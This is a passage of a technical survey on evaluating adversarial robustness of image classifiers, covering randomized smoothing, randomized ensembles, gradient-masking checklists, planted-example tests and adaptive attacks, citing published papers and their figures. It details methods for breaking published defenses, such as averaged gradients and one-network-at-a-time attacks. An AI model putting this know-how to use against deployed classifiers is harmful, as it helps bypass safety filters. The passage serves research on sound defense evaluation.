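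They measured the effect on randomized smoothing, a defense that classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture and split the results into groups to simulate repeated votes. The random version's accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew, even with 100 copies per vote, while the accuracy of the version with fixed noise stayed level.

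How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Randomness helps someone who wants to get one prohibited picture past a filter, because one mistake is enough. But once a spammer finds a picture that fools a deterministic defense, they can send it to a million people and every copy will get through. A random defense that errs on 20% of runs would stop about 800,000 of those copies. If an attack has to fool ten checks in a row, the same defense lets it through about once in ten million tries. Randomness leaves the average number of mistakes unchanged but spreads them more evenly over the pictures.

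The argument also assumes that an attacker can retry without limit or penalty. A service could block an account after several rejected uploads, or store its answer to each picture and return it if the picture is sent again. Storing answers helps little, because the attacker can change one color value by one level and the picture counts as new. But a persistent attacker can also try thousands of different changes against a deterministic defense, and p^N describes only an attacker who keeps sending the same one.

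*Stochastic Security* argues that evaluators should judge a defense by its average output over all possible random draws, which is a fixed function of the picture, and should not count a single lucky failure. If the defender averages many runs, p, the chance that a single attempt with a given picture succeeds, is close to 0 or 1 for most pictures, so an attacker gains little by sending them again. A language model that samples one answer at a time lacks this protection.

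### Running defenses with fixed noise

Resubmission shows that randomness can hurt a defense. To test whether it also helps, Lucas and colleagues made fixed versions of three random defenses by resetting the seed, the number that determines a computer's sequence of random draws, before every prediction. They then attacked the random and fixed versions with PGD on CIFAR-10.

Randomized smoothing had the same robust accuracy with and without fresh noise once each vote used about five noisy copies, far fewer than the 100 in the original design. Lucas and colleagues concluded that the protection comes from pooling several predictions around the picture, and that fresh noise adds nothing. The next defense, by Grathwohl, Wang and Jacobsen, adds noise once and then refines the picture with an energy-based model. It did almost equally well with and without fresh noise at all four perturbation limits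 tested, whether it used one, two or five parallel copies.

DiffPure, by contrast, kept 67% accuracy with one fixed seed, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% when it cycled through three, the same as the fully random version. Lucas and colleagues noted that DiffPure with one seed kept 76% of the fully random version's accuracy, and inferred that most of its robustness comes from the denoising rather than the noise.

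These figures can't support that inference. DiffPure's reported accuracy on clean images was 89.02%, so an attack that leaves it at 88% has barely lowered it. Attacks using exact gradients later reduced the random version's accuracy to 42.75%, well below what Lucas and colleagues measured for the supposedly weaker fixed version. All three of their scores are loose upper bounds, so the ratio between two of them is weak evidence of where robustness comes from.

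The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that fresh noise obstructed this attack, since the same attack did 21 points better when the noise was fixed. Alternating between two seeds was enough to restore most of that obstruction. But an attacker who knows both seeds can average over them exactly, so the alternation is unlikely to have made DiffPure 16 points more robust.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, ran a similar test and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared a purifier that adds noise both before and during denoising with one that adds it only before, and they told the attacker the exact values of the initial noise. The purifier that adds noise only before denoising lost nearly all its robustness, while the other kept much of its robustness until the attacker also knew the noise added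 during denoising. The protection therefore came from whatever noise the attacker did not know. If the initial noise had protected pictures by washing out the attacker's changes, knowledge of that noise should have affected both purifiers about equally.

This result may also explain part of DiffPure's 67%. Lucas and colleagues describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component, but its denoising steps add noise too. If their seed reset did not cover those steps, their fixed version was still partly random.

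In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) report 16.8% accuracy when the attacker knew the noise, compared with about 46% in re-evaluations where the attacker did not. They therefore count as genuine only the part of a purifier's measured robustness that remains when the noise is fixed. They attribute the rest to gradient masking that averaging over draws does not remove.

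Liu and Wei also found that purification moves an attacked picture farther from the original, not back toward it as DiffPure's designers suggested. On CIFAR-10, attacked pictures started at an l2 distance of about 1.1 from the originals and ended 3.6 away. Most of that movement depended on the noise, which affected the output about 170 times as much as small differences between inputs did. With the noise fixed, however, the purifier drew nearby pictures together, shrinking a neighborhood of radius 1.0 to 0.24. The attacker's change therefore does get smaller when measured against what the purifier would have produced without the attack. Liu and Wei found that the amount of shrinkage predicts how much robustness remains with fixed noise, which supports Lucas and colleagues' view that part of the protection is deterministic.

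The remaining 29 points, between 16.8% and 46%, may not all be gradient masking. An attacker who knows the noise can tailor a different change to each draw, but an ordinary white-box attacker has to pick one change before the defense draws its noise. If no single change works for most draws, the averaged attack falls short because no better one exists, and the 29 points are real protection against an attacker who gets one attempt. If there is a change that does work and the attack missed it, the 29 points are masking. Neither study shows which explanation is correct. Liu and colleagues found that the loss rises steeply along the direction computed from known noise and only gently along the averaged direction, but either explanation would account for that.

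### Randomized smoothing

In randomized smoothing the randomness comes with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and define a new one, g:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P( f(x + ε) = c ), where ε is drawn from N(0, σ²I)

That is, g returns the label that f gives most often when bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ is added to every value of the picture. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every picture within an l2 distance of

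R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof compares two clouds of noisy pictures, one around the original x and the other around the attacked picture x + δ. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, a typical noisy copy lies about 28 away from the center of its cloud. A shift of 0.64 hardly moves such a cloud, so the two overlap heavily and f must give similar proportions of labels in both. The worst case is a classifier whose mistakes all lie on the side toward which the attacker moves, behind a straight boundary. For that classifier, the probability of the original label after the shift is

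Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift and Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. In the example, it falls from 90% to 61% at a distance of 0.5 and reaches 50% at 0.64, where another label could win. Every other classifier with the same p_A does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius can't be improved without knowing more about f.

Nothing in this argument involves an attack or a gradient, so there is nothing for gradient masking to distort. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper bound on the true figure, whereas certified accuracy, the share of pictures that g labels correctly with a radius above a given limit, is a lower bound. For ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reported these values:

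| l2 distance | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The distances are small. At a distance of 1.0, an attacker can change about 1,000 of an ImageNet picture's 150,528 values by 8 levels each. The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 per value allows an l2 distance of up to 1.74, so the radius of 0.64 in the example doesn't cover it. To reach 1.74 with σ = 0.5, f would have to give the same label to 99.975% of noisy copies. A larger σ extends the radius but also hides more of the picture, which is why clean accuracy decreases down the table.

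Unusually for a randomized defense, the classifier g is a fixed function that always gives the same picture the same label. But nobody can compute its probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates them by sampling. To certify a picture, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p_A, with at most a 0.1% chance of error. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the defender can conclude only that p_A is above 99.993%, so no certified radius can exceed about 3.8σ.

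Ordinary predictions are much faster, taking 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. They also use a rule that makes the resubmission attack much less effective. The defense returns no label unless the winning label is far enough ahead, and the threshold keeps the chance of returning a label other than g's below 0.1% per attempt. After 100 attempts, an attacker has at most a 9.5% chance of having seen such a label. Lucas and colleagues counted plain majority votes, without this rule. The rule left 12% of ordinary ImageNet pictures without a label when the defense used 100 copies, and 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker can also alter a picture so that the top two labels are nearly tied and the defense keeps returning no label.

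### When the attacker knows the noise

The certificate no longer holds if the defender reuses the same noise for every prediction and the attacker knows it, because the defense is then a deterministic classifier that the theorem doesn't cover. The defender can estimate g from noisy copies only if the noise is independent of the picture. An attacker who knows the 100 noise patterns can choose a change that moves those copies into regions where f is wrong. Those regions may make up only 10% of the whole cloud, so g would still be right, but the defense would report a wrong label because it takes the majority vote of those 100 copies.

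Lucas and colleagues accept this, and were surprised that PGD did no better against known noise than against fresh noise in their test. The attack may have been too weak to exploit the known noise, or a moderate number of copies may already be hard to fool all at once. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that if the defender draws the noise in advance and takes a majority vote over enough copies, the fixed classifier will very probably be about as robust as the random one. It is enough for the number of copies to grow with the logarithm of the number of inputs the attacker can choose from.

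A textbook bound on majority votes gives a rough idea of that number. Suppose f labels at least 90% of noisy copies correctly for every CIFAR-10 picture the attacker is allowed to produce. With t draws, the chance that the vote is wrong for any one such picture is at most e^(−0.32t). There are 17^3,072 such pictures, or about e^8,704, so about 27,000 draws make it 99.9% certain that the vote is right for all of them, whatever the attacker knows. A defense with 100 draws uses far fewer, so its robustness with a known seed still has to be tested.

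Attackers may predict the noise, or even control it. Liu and colleagues note that someone who knows the state of the random number generator knows every later draw. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), the attacker tampers with the generator so that the noise used in smoothing no longer follows the bell curve that the proof assumes, which makes the results unreliable. The altered generator still passed the official randomness tests of NIST, the US standards agency, at their default settings. A smoothing certificate therefore depends on a random number generator that evaluators of machine-learning models rarely inspect.

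### Does mixing classifiers help?

Smoothing uses noise to estimate a fixed classifier. Dhillon and colleagues had instead borrowed from game theory the idea that unpredictability itself protects. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) formalize this idea in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They start with any deterministic classifier h1 and the best attack on it, build a second classifier h2 to withstand exactly that attack, and choose between the two at random for each prediction. Attacks on one will often fail on the other. They prove that with suitable probabilities this mixture is strictly more robust than h1.

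In one toy example, an attacker can flip 8 points by pushing them across the boundary of an ordinary classifier. Adversarial training blocks 5 of these attacks but makes 4 new ones possible, which leaves 7. An even random mixture of the two classifiers leaves 2 of the original attacks unchanged, makes the other 6 succeed only half the time, and adds 3 new ones that also succeed half the time, so the attacker flips 6.5 points on average.

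The theorem assumes that the attacker incurs a penalty for changing a picture. If a successful attack scores 1 and changing the picture subtracts λ, the probability of using h2 must be smaller than λ. An attack that fools only h2 then lowers the attacker's expected score, so the attacker has no reason to exploit h2's own weaknesses, while h2 still defeats some attacks on h1. As λ approaches zero, so does the share of h2 for which the proof works. Standard robustness tests apply no penalty, so the theorem does not cover them when h2 makes 20% of predictions, as it did in Pinot and colleagues' experiments.

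Those experiments used an adversarially trained network as h1 and trained h2 on adversarial examples made against it. The mixture kept 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Because there were only two networks, the attack averaged the loss over them exactly, so sampling noise did not obscure the gradient.

Averaging the loss over a defense's random choices can itself make an attack fail. Suppose an attacker must move a point more than 1 unit to the right to fool one linear classifier, and more than 1 unit up to fool another, but can move it only 1.2 units in total. Moving it 1.2 units to the right fools the first classifier, and so fools an even mixture of the two half the time. The gradient of the averaged loss points diagonally, and a step of 1.2 units in that direction moves the point only 0.85 units each way, which fools neither. Dbouk and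 Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, prove that an attack on the averaged loss can miss adversarial examples in this way. When they gave the attack ten random restarts, it reached a higher averaged loss but fooled the mixture less often, and measured accuracy rose from 61.10% to 62.95%.

Their own attack takes the networks one at a time, starting with the one the defense uses most. For each network, it finds the nearest decision boundary, adjusts the current change to the input to cross it, and keeps the adjustment only if the mixture's expected accuracy doesn't rise. The table compares the two attacks on mixtures built by Pinot and colleagues' method.

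| Pictures and limit | Adversarial training alone | Mixture, averaged loss | Mixture, one network at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

The mixtures are less robust than the adversarially trained network alone. They used that network for about 90% of predictions, and 90% of 45.66% is 41.1%, so on CIFAR-10 the added network seems to have contributed almost nothing under attack. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probabilities, the best choice was always to use only the adversarially trained network.

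This refutes one way of building mixtures, but mixing can still work in principle. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, work out exactly when it does. For each picture, take the share of classifiers that the attacker could fool with a change made for each one separately, and subtract the largest share that a single change can fool. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a game in which each player tries to outguess the other. Then

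error of the mixture under attack = average error of its members under attack − average matching penny gap

If the same changes fool all the members, the gap is zero and the best single member does at least as well as the mixture. Dbouk and Shanbhag found a gap in practice when they mixed three networks trained to have different weaknesses. Each network's accuracy fell to 0% under attacks aimed at it but stayed at about 87% under attacks aimed at the others. The even mixture would have kept 67% accuracy if no change could fool two networks at once, but it kept 14.88% under Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack. That may be a real gain over its members, but a single adversarially trained network does three times as well.

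A mixture that is more robust than each of its members may still be less robust than some other deterministic classifier. For tasks with two classes, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that there is always a deterministic classifier at least as robust as the random one. Let h(x) be the probability that the random classifier answers "cat". A fixed rule can answer "cat" whenever h(x) exceeds a threshold, and if the threshold is chosen at random between 0 and 1, this rule behaves just like the original classifier. An attacker who wants to turn a cat into "not cat" does best by making h(x) as low as possible, whatever the threshold is, so hiding the threshold doesn't help the defender. The random classifier's robustness is therefore an average over the thresholds, and the best threshold does at least as well as that average. For a mixture of networks, the resulting rule is a weighted vote. For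 a classifier that adds noise to its input, it is randomized smoothing with an adjustable threshold in place of one half.

The argument fails with three classes, because making a picture look less like a cat can mean making it look like a dog or like a ship, and these may require different changes. Suppose there is one picture from each class, and an attacker can turn any two of them into the same picture but not all three. A deterministic classifier has to give each shared picture a single label. If it labels both of the cat's shared pictures "cat", it gets the dog and the ship wrong under attack. No other labeling gets more than one of the three right, so its accuracy under attack is at most 33%. A random classifier that tosses a coin between the two possible labels gets each one right half the time, for an accuracy of 50%.

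That advantage lasts for only one attempt. If the attacker can send the same picture twice, the coin-tossing classifier survives both attempts 25% of the time, while the deterministic one still survives 33% of the time. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues state that their theory concerns the average error rate, and that Lucas and colleagues studied an attacker who needs one success in many tries. So the two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

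*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, including Pinot, constructs several such multiclass cases in which randomness greatly reduces the lowest achievable error, and identifies three conditions the data must meet for this to happen. The example above requires pictures of different classes so close together that an attacker can make them identical. At 8/255, a picture of a cat and a picture of a ship would have to differ by no more than 16 levels in any color value, which must be very rare among photographs.

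For image classifiers, randomness probably can't improve much on the ideal deterministic classifier. But nobody knows how to train that classifier, and a mixture that picks at random among the networks people can train might still do better than any of them alone. It would also take less compute than a weighted vote, because it runs one network per prediction instead of all of them. Dbouk and Shanbhag, who had broken the earlier mixtures, derived the conditions under which a mixture is useful and proposed a method for training one in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023).

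## Tests meant to detect masked gradients

Almost every defense in the previous sections took a new attack to break. As an easier check, evaluators have also searched the results of ordinary attacks for signs that the attacks missed adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues listed five such signs in 2018.

| Warning sign | Why it should not happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack can correct its course after each step | Random resizing and padding kept 32.8% accuracy under a one-step attack and 62.9% under an iterative one |
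| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | The white-box attacker could run the black-box attack too | Thermometer encoding kept 67% under the black-box attack and 80% under the white-box one |
| An attack with no limit on the change falls short of 100% success | The attacker could swap in a picture of another class | Sabre's designers reported 92.66% accuracy at a limit of 0.5 |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss | Random changes are far weaker than changes that follow a useful gradient | k-Winners-Take-All, in the grid search described below |
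| A larger limit does not raise the success rate | The larger limit allows every change that the smaller one does | A ballot classifier kept 16.8% at 4/255 and 64.7% at 16/255 |

The two attacks in the first row had different limits, so that example is only suggestive. Athalye and colleagues suggested randomly sampling 100,000 or more points per image.

When a test shows signs of masked gradients, the attack has probably missed something, but the cause may be poor settings rather than masking. For example, seven PGD steps of 2/255 can't move a color value more than 14/255 from its starting point. If a tester raises the perturbation limit to 64/255 without changing the number or size of the steps, the success rate may change little even on a network with good gradients.

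The thermometer encoding figures came from the defense's own paper. The gap between them showed that the white-box attack had missed adversarial examples for at least 13% of the images, but not that a better attack would reduce accuracy to 30%.

### From warning signs to a checklist

Athalye and colleagues wrote that the signs might not cover every case of masking. They also mentioned that Mądry and colleagues had run all five tests on adversarial training, the defense that held up best, and this may have helped make a clean result look like proof of soundness. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that used the list to decide whether a defense owed its success to masking. But a masked defense can show none of the signs, so a clean result is at most weak evidence of soundness.

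Papers have continued to rely on these signs despite that criticism. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) lists the five signs in a table and reports that its defense "passes all checks". *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) checks three properties taken from the same guidelines. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, relies partly on the absence of one sign. White-box attacks had an effect and transferred attacks did not, which the paper calls inconsistent with masking. Transferred attacks are often weak, so their failure here is little evidence against masking.

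The checklist can miss masked gradients in spiking networks. Units in these networks send all-or-nothing pulses, which have no useful slope, so attackers substitute a smooth stand-in for the gradient. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, argue that vanishing gradients make gradient-based tests of these networks unreliable, and that nobody knows how well the improved stand-ins work under strong attacks. If the one-step attack and PGD both use the same poor stand-in, PGD can still outperform the one-step attack, and the checklist's first sign of masked gradients does not appear.

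### A defense that passed all five

Popovic and colleagues wanted a concrete counterexample, and picked a defense by Rakin, He and Fan (2018), *Parametric Noise Injection*. It adds fresh noise to the network's weights for every prediction:

w̃ = w + α · η, where η is drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here w is a weight and σ is the standard deviation of the weights in its layer. The network learns one noise level α per layer during adversarial training with PGD. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a small network with this noise kept 45.9% accuracy under PGD, compared with 39.1% for adversarial training alone.

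Rakin and colleagues reported a "pass" on each of the five signs, but they never ran a random search for the sampling test. They argued that this test applies only when gradient attacks find nothing, and PGD did break their network at larger limits. This seems to merit less than a pass, because PGD at 8/255 had failed on 46% of the pictures, and a random search would have been informative on those.

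Their results also contained a warning sign that isn't on the list. When they switched off the noise after training, accuracy under PGD fell to 31.5%, well below that of adversarial training without any noise. They considered whether the noise was only weakening the attack and decided that it wasn't, partly because accuracy stopped falling after about 40 attack steps. They reasoned that if noisy gradients were the obstacle, more steps should eventually have broken the defense. But PGD with noisy gradients and a fixed step size also levels off, because wrong steps undo progress as fast as right steps make it.

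Averaging the gradients over many draws of the noise directly tests whether the noise is masking them. Popovic and colleagues did this on ImageNet with two networks. They used 25 draws per step for a ResNet-50 on 100 randomly chosen classes, and 5 draws per step for DeiT-S, a transformer, on all 1,000 classes. The PGD attack took ten steps and restarted five times.

| Network and limit | Adversarial training alone, PGD | Noise added, PGD | Noise added, PGD with EOT |
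|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.3% | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

Further tests varied where the noise was added and how many separate noise levels the network learned. In all 16 combinations, the noise appeared to improve robustness under plain PGD and to reduce it under PGD with averaging.

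The checklist missed this masking because the noise weakened the attacks without changing their ranking. On the ResNet-50 at 4/255, the one-step attack left 71.2% accuracy and PGD left 60.6%, which is the order expected on a sound defense. The checklist detects masking severe enough to make a stronger attack do worse than a weaker one, and masking that inflates accuracy by ten or fifteen points may not be that severe.

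The counterexample has two weaknesses. Popovic and colleagues took the five passes from the original paper, which used CIFAR-10 and smaller networks, and did not repeat the checks on ImageNet. The averaged attack also computed 25 gradients per step on the ResNet-50, while the attack on the network without noise computed only one. A longer attack might have lowered that baseline too, so the claim that the noise does harm is less certain than the claim that its benefit disappears. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT attacks to the checks, but warn that the checks may still miss some masking.

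### When black-box attacks do expose masking

The second sign can still catch masking that nobody designed. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, studied a popular form of adversarial training that minimizes

CE( f(x), y ) + β · KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

The first term is the usual loss on the clean picture. The second, weighted by β, penalizes any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked pictures. They trained the same network on CIFAR-100 with the same settings but different random seeds, and compared two of the runs.

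| Attack | Regular run | Masked run |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

A developer who chose between the networks by PGD score, as many do, would have picked the one with half the robustness. With β at 3 and these settings, 7 of 10 runs had a PGD accuracy at least 8 points above the accuracy under Square Attack. With β at 1, all of them did, and with β at 6, at most one in ten did. RobustBench now flags a model when Square Attack does better than the gradient attacks. The flag is of little use for randomized defenses, because randomness hinders gradient-free attacks too.

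Li and colleagues also looked at the gradients themselves, using a quantity called the first-order stationary condition:

max over allowed δ of ( x + δ − x_k ) · ∇L(x_k)

Here x_k is the picture at the end of the attack. The formula uses the gradient at x_k to estimate how much further the loss could rise if the attacker moved to the best permitted point. The value is near zero if PGD has gone as far as it can along the gradient, and high if the gradient keeps changing direction and PGD gets stuck. It rose sharply in the masked runs. But a gradient of zero also gives a value of zero, so a network whose gradients had vanished, like a defensively distilled one, would get a perfect score. This is one reason to combine several signals. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) does so in an automated screen that flags a model when two out of three signals indicate masking.

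*DRIFT* (2025) uses another direct check to defend its claim of robustness. It compares the slope that the gradient predicts in a direction v with the slope measured from two nearby pictures:

v · ∇L(x) and ( L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv) ) / 2η

The test used ten random directions per picture and steps η from 0.0001 to 0.01, and the two slopes mostly agreed to within about 0.01. A check like this would probably have exposed the flaw in the original Sabre evaluation, which replaced a working gradient with a stand-in. But it can't rule out gradients that are correct but useless, such as those of a k-Winners-Take-All network, where the two slopes agree as long as η is too small to reach the next jump.

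### Searching a small slice completely

Random sampling searches 3,072 dimensions poorly, even with 100,000 points. Lucas and colleagues made the comparison more practical by shrinking the space. They chose between one and six perpendicular directions around a picture, divided each into evenly spaced values, and ran the classifier on every combination within the l2 limit of 0.5. They used 1,001 values for one direction and 9 per direction for six. The six-direction grid has 9^6, or 531,441, points before those outside the limit are discarded. They then ran PGD in the same slice, along with a random search that tried as many points as the grid.

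The classifier has to be deterministic, because otherwise a point could count as adversarial in one run and not in the next. k-Winners-Take-All is deterministic, and Tramèr and colleagues had already broken it, so Lucas and colleagues knew what the search ought to find. The table shows the share of vulnerable pictures that each method found, counting a picture as vulnerable if any of the methods fooled the network on it.

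| Search within the slice | Undefended network | k-Winners-Take-All |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 98% | 95% |
| Random points | 99% | 88% |
| PGD, one run | 92% | 63% |
| PGD, 10 restarts | 100% | 86% |
| PGD, 20 restarts | 100% | 91% |

On the undefended network, PGD found every vulnerable picture within a few restarts. On the defended network, a single run missed more than a third of them, and random points did better than PGD with ten restarts. Part of PGD's recovery with more restarts may come from the random sampling that restarting adds. The recovery was also weakest in the largest slices. With six directions, PGD found 83% of the vulnerable pictures after 20 restarts, while the grid found all of them.

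A six-dimensional slice leaves out nearly all of the space around a picture, so an adversarial example that needs thousands of coordinated changes will usually lie outside it. The grid is also coarse, with nine values per direction and more than a tenth of a unit between neighboring points. An adversarial region can fit between those points or near the edge of the permitted ball, which the grid covers poorly. Lucas and colleagues added the random points for this reason.

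If none of the methods finds anything, the slice may contain no adversarial examples, and the comparison gives no information about the gradients. This is probably most common with adversarially trained networks, where an evaluator would most like an answer. Lucas and colleagues reported the search only for the two networks in the table.

### Monitoring the attack as it runs

The tests described so far compare results from different searches. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, instead look for faults within a single attack. They define six indicators of such faults and give a remedy for each.

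| Fault | When the indicator triggers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA, or working from the logits |
| Unstable loss | The loss differs by 10% or more on average at 100 random points within an l2 distance of 0.001 | Average over many points |
| Discarded success | The attack passes through an adversarial picture but returns a later one that isn't | Return the best picture |
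| Unfinished search | The last 10 steps still bring at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or larger ones |
| Poor stand-in | The picture fools the attacker's stand-in model but not the defense | Attack the whole defense |
| Stuck search | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

The last test reuses the third of the 2018 signs. Discarding a successful attack result is a programming mistake, which Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries.

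At least one indicator triggered on the original evaluation of each of seven defenses, using 100 images per evaluation. Six of those evaluations were already known to be wrong. The remedies cut accuracy under attack from 95% to 1% for defensive distillation, from 48% to 0% for an ensemble that its designers had tested with only ten PGD steps, and from 74% to 1% for a defense based on JPEG compression. No indicator triggered for an undefended network or for an adversarially trained one that kept 48% accuracy.

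For k-Winners-Take-All, the remedies lowered accuracy from 67% to 9%, but the indicators for an unfinished search and a stuck search stayed on. Those warnings were correct, since Tramèr and colleagues had reached 0% accuracy by averaging over ten times as many points per step.

Other warnings are harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues ran two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks on six more published defenses, most from RobustBench, and the stuck-search indicator triggered for all six. They call these evaluations unreliable, but they did not follow up with attacks that lowered the scores. The indicator applies to attacks with no limit on how much they change the picture, and an attack can get stuck far from the original picture yet still search effectively within 8/255 of it. They also checked only ten pictures per model, and for most models the indicator triggered on five or fewer.

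An evaluation that triggers none of the indicators also does not establish that a defense works. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge this and compare their method to software testing, which can remove known kinds of bugs but does not show that none remain.

### Planting an adversarial example

When an attack fails in any of these tests, the evaluator can't tell whether there was an adversarial example to find. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) remove that doubt by building a version of the defended network that certainly has an adversarial example and checking whether the defender's attack finds it.

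They do this separately for each test picture. They add random changes well inside the limit to copies of the picture, and label these copies and the original 0. Then they make one or more copies with changes exactly at the limit and label those 1. They keep every layer of the defended network except the last, and train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart. If it separates them perfectly, each picture labeled 1 is an adversarial example for the original, within the limit. If it can't, they skip the picture. They also rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the old ones, since very large or very small logits alone can stop an attack.

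The evaluator now runs the original attack on the modified network. Zimmermann and colleagues require the attack to succeed on at least 95% of the pictures. If it can't find an adversarial example that is known to exist in the modified network, its failure to find one in the real network is no reason to believe that none exists.

The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defenses failed the test. Nobody had yet broken two of the eleven. One of these, by Anindya Sarkar and colleagues, had reported 60.15% robust accuracy, but the attack used in its original evaluation found the planted example only 4% of the time because a bug let some of the network's internal statistics keep changing while the attack ran. With the statistics frozen and 75 PGD steps instead of 20, the attack found every planted example, and the defense's accuracy fell to 1% or less. The other was a detector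 meant to reject adversarial pictures. Its designers had attacked only the classifier, and an attack on both the classifier and the detector cut accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The test gets harder with more harmless pictures in the first group, and easier with more planted pictures or when the new layer's boundary is moved away from them. Zimmermann and colleagues compared three attacks that had left one defense with 32%, 8% and 0.7% accuracy. As they moved the boundary closer to the planted pictures, the two weaker attacks began to fail, while the strongest still succeeded every time. They advise starting with a hard version and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds, then checking that random guessing with the same number of tries does much worse. Without that comparison, a designer could keep making the test easier until any attack passed.

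Two bad evaluations passed the test. One passed because random guessing found the planted example more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't make the test harder. In the other, the attack was fine, but the designers had aimed it away from the label the network predicted when they should have aimed it away from the true label. When the network had already misclassified a picture, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test could not reveal this error because the modified network always labels the original picture correctly.

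An attack that fails the test can still break a defense. Four of the improved attacks that had broken these defenses also scored below 95%, which suggests that even stronger attacks exist. And an attack can pass the test but miss the real network's adversarial examples, because the planted ones depend on a last layer that the real network doesn't have.

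## Adaptive attacks as the standard of evaluation

A tester who discovers that an attack was faulty still has to design a better one. Testers design an adaptive attack for a particular defense, knowing how the finished defense works. BPDA against thermometer encoding and exact gradients against DiffPure were both adaptive attacks. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues called adaptive testing the most important section of any paper that proposes a defense, and wrote that tests with other attacks have very limited value.

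### The rules

Four rules define the standard, and the 2019 guide contains the reasoning behind all of them.

An adaptive evaluation assumes that the attacker knows the whole defense, a rule that comes from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Users can quickly replace a leaked key, but they have to rebuild the system if its design leaks. Carlini and colleagues therefore let a defender keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by sending queries. Random numbers generated afresh for each image meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

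The rule also excludes tests with an attacker who is unaware of the defense. Carlini and Wagner ran such tests in 2017, but only to show that some defenses failed even against an attacker this weak. They later regretted not making this clear and discouraged others from citing the work to justify testing only against weak attackers.

The tester sets no artificial limit on the attack's computation. A threat model can restrict how far the attacker may change a picture, but almost any real attacker who can run 100 steps of PGD can also run 1,000. The guide's test is to double the number of steps and see whether the success rate rises. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, white-box attacks usually level off within 100 to 1,000 steps, though an attack on one defense took a million. Leveling off is necessary but does not prove that the attack is good, since PGD with noisy gradients levels off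 too.

In an adaptive evaluation, the final attack comes after the last change to the defense. Designers run attacks during development and adjust the defense until those attacks fail, so the finished defense is tuned to attacks that were aimed at an older version. Each of Sabre's four versions, for example, needed a different change to the attack. For the same reason, the guide warns against testing an adversarially trained network only with the attack used to train it.

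The last rule is to count the worst result for each input, as AutoAttack does:

accuracy under attack = average over x of [ min over a of c(a(x)) ]

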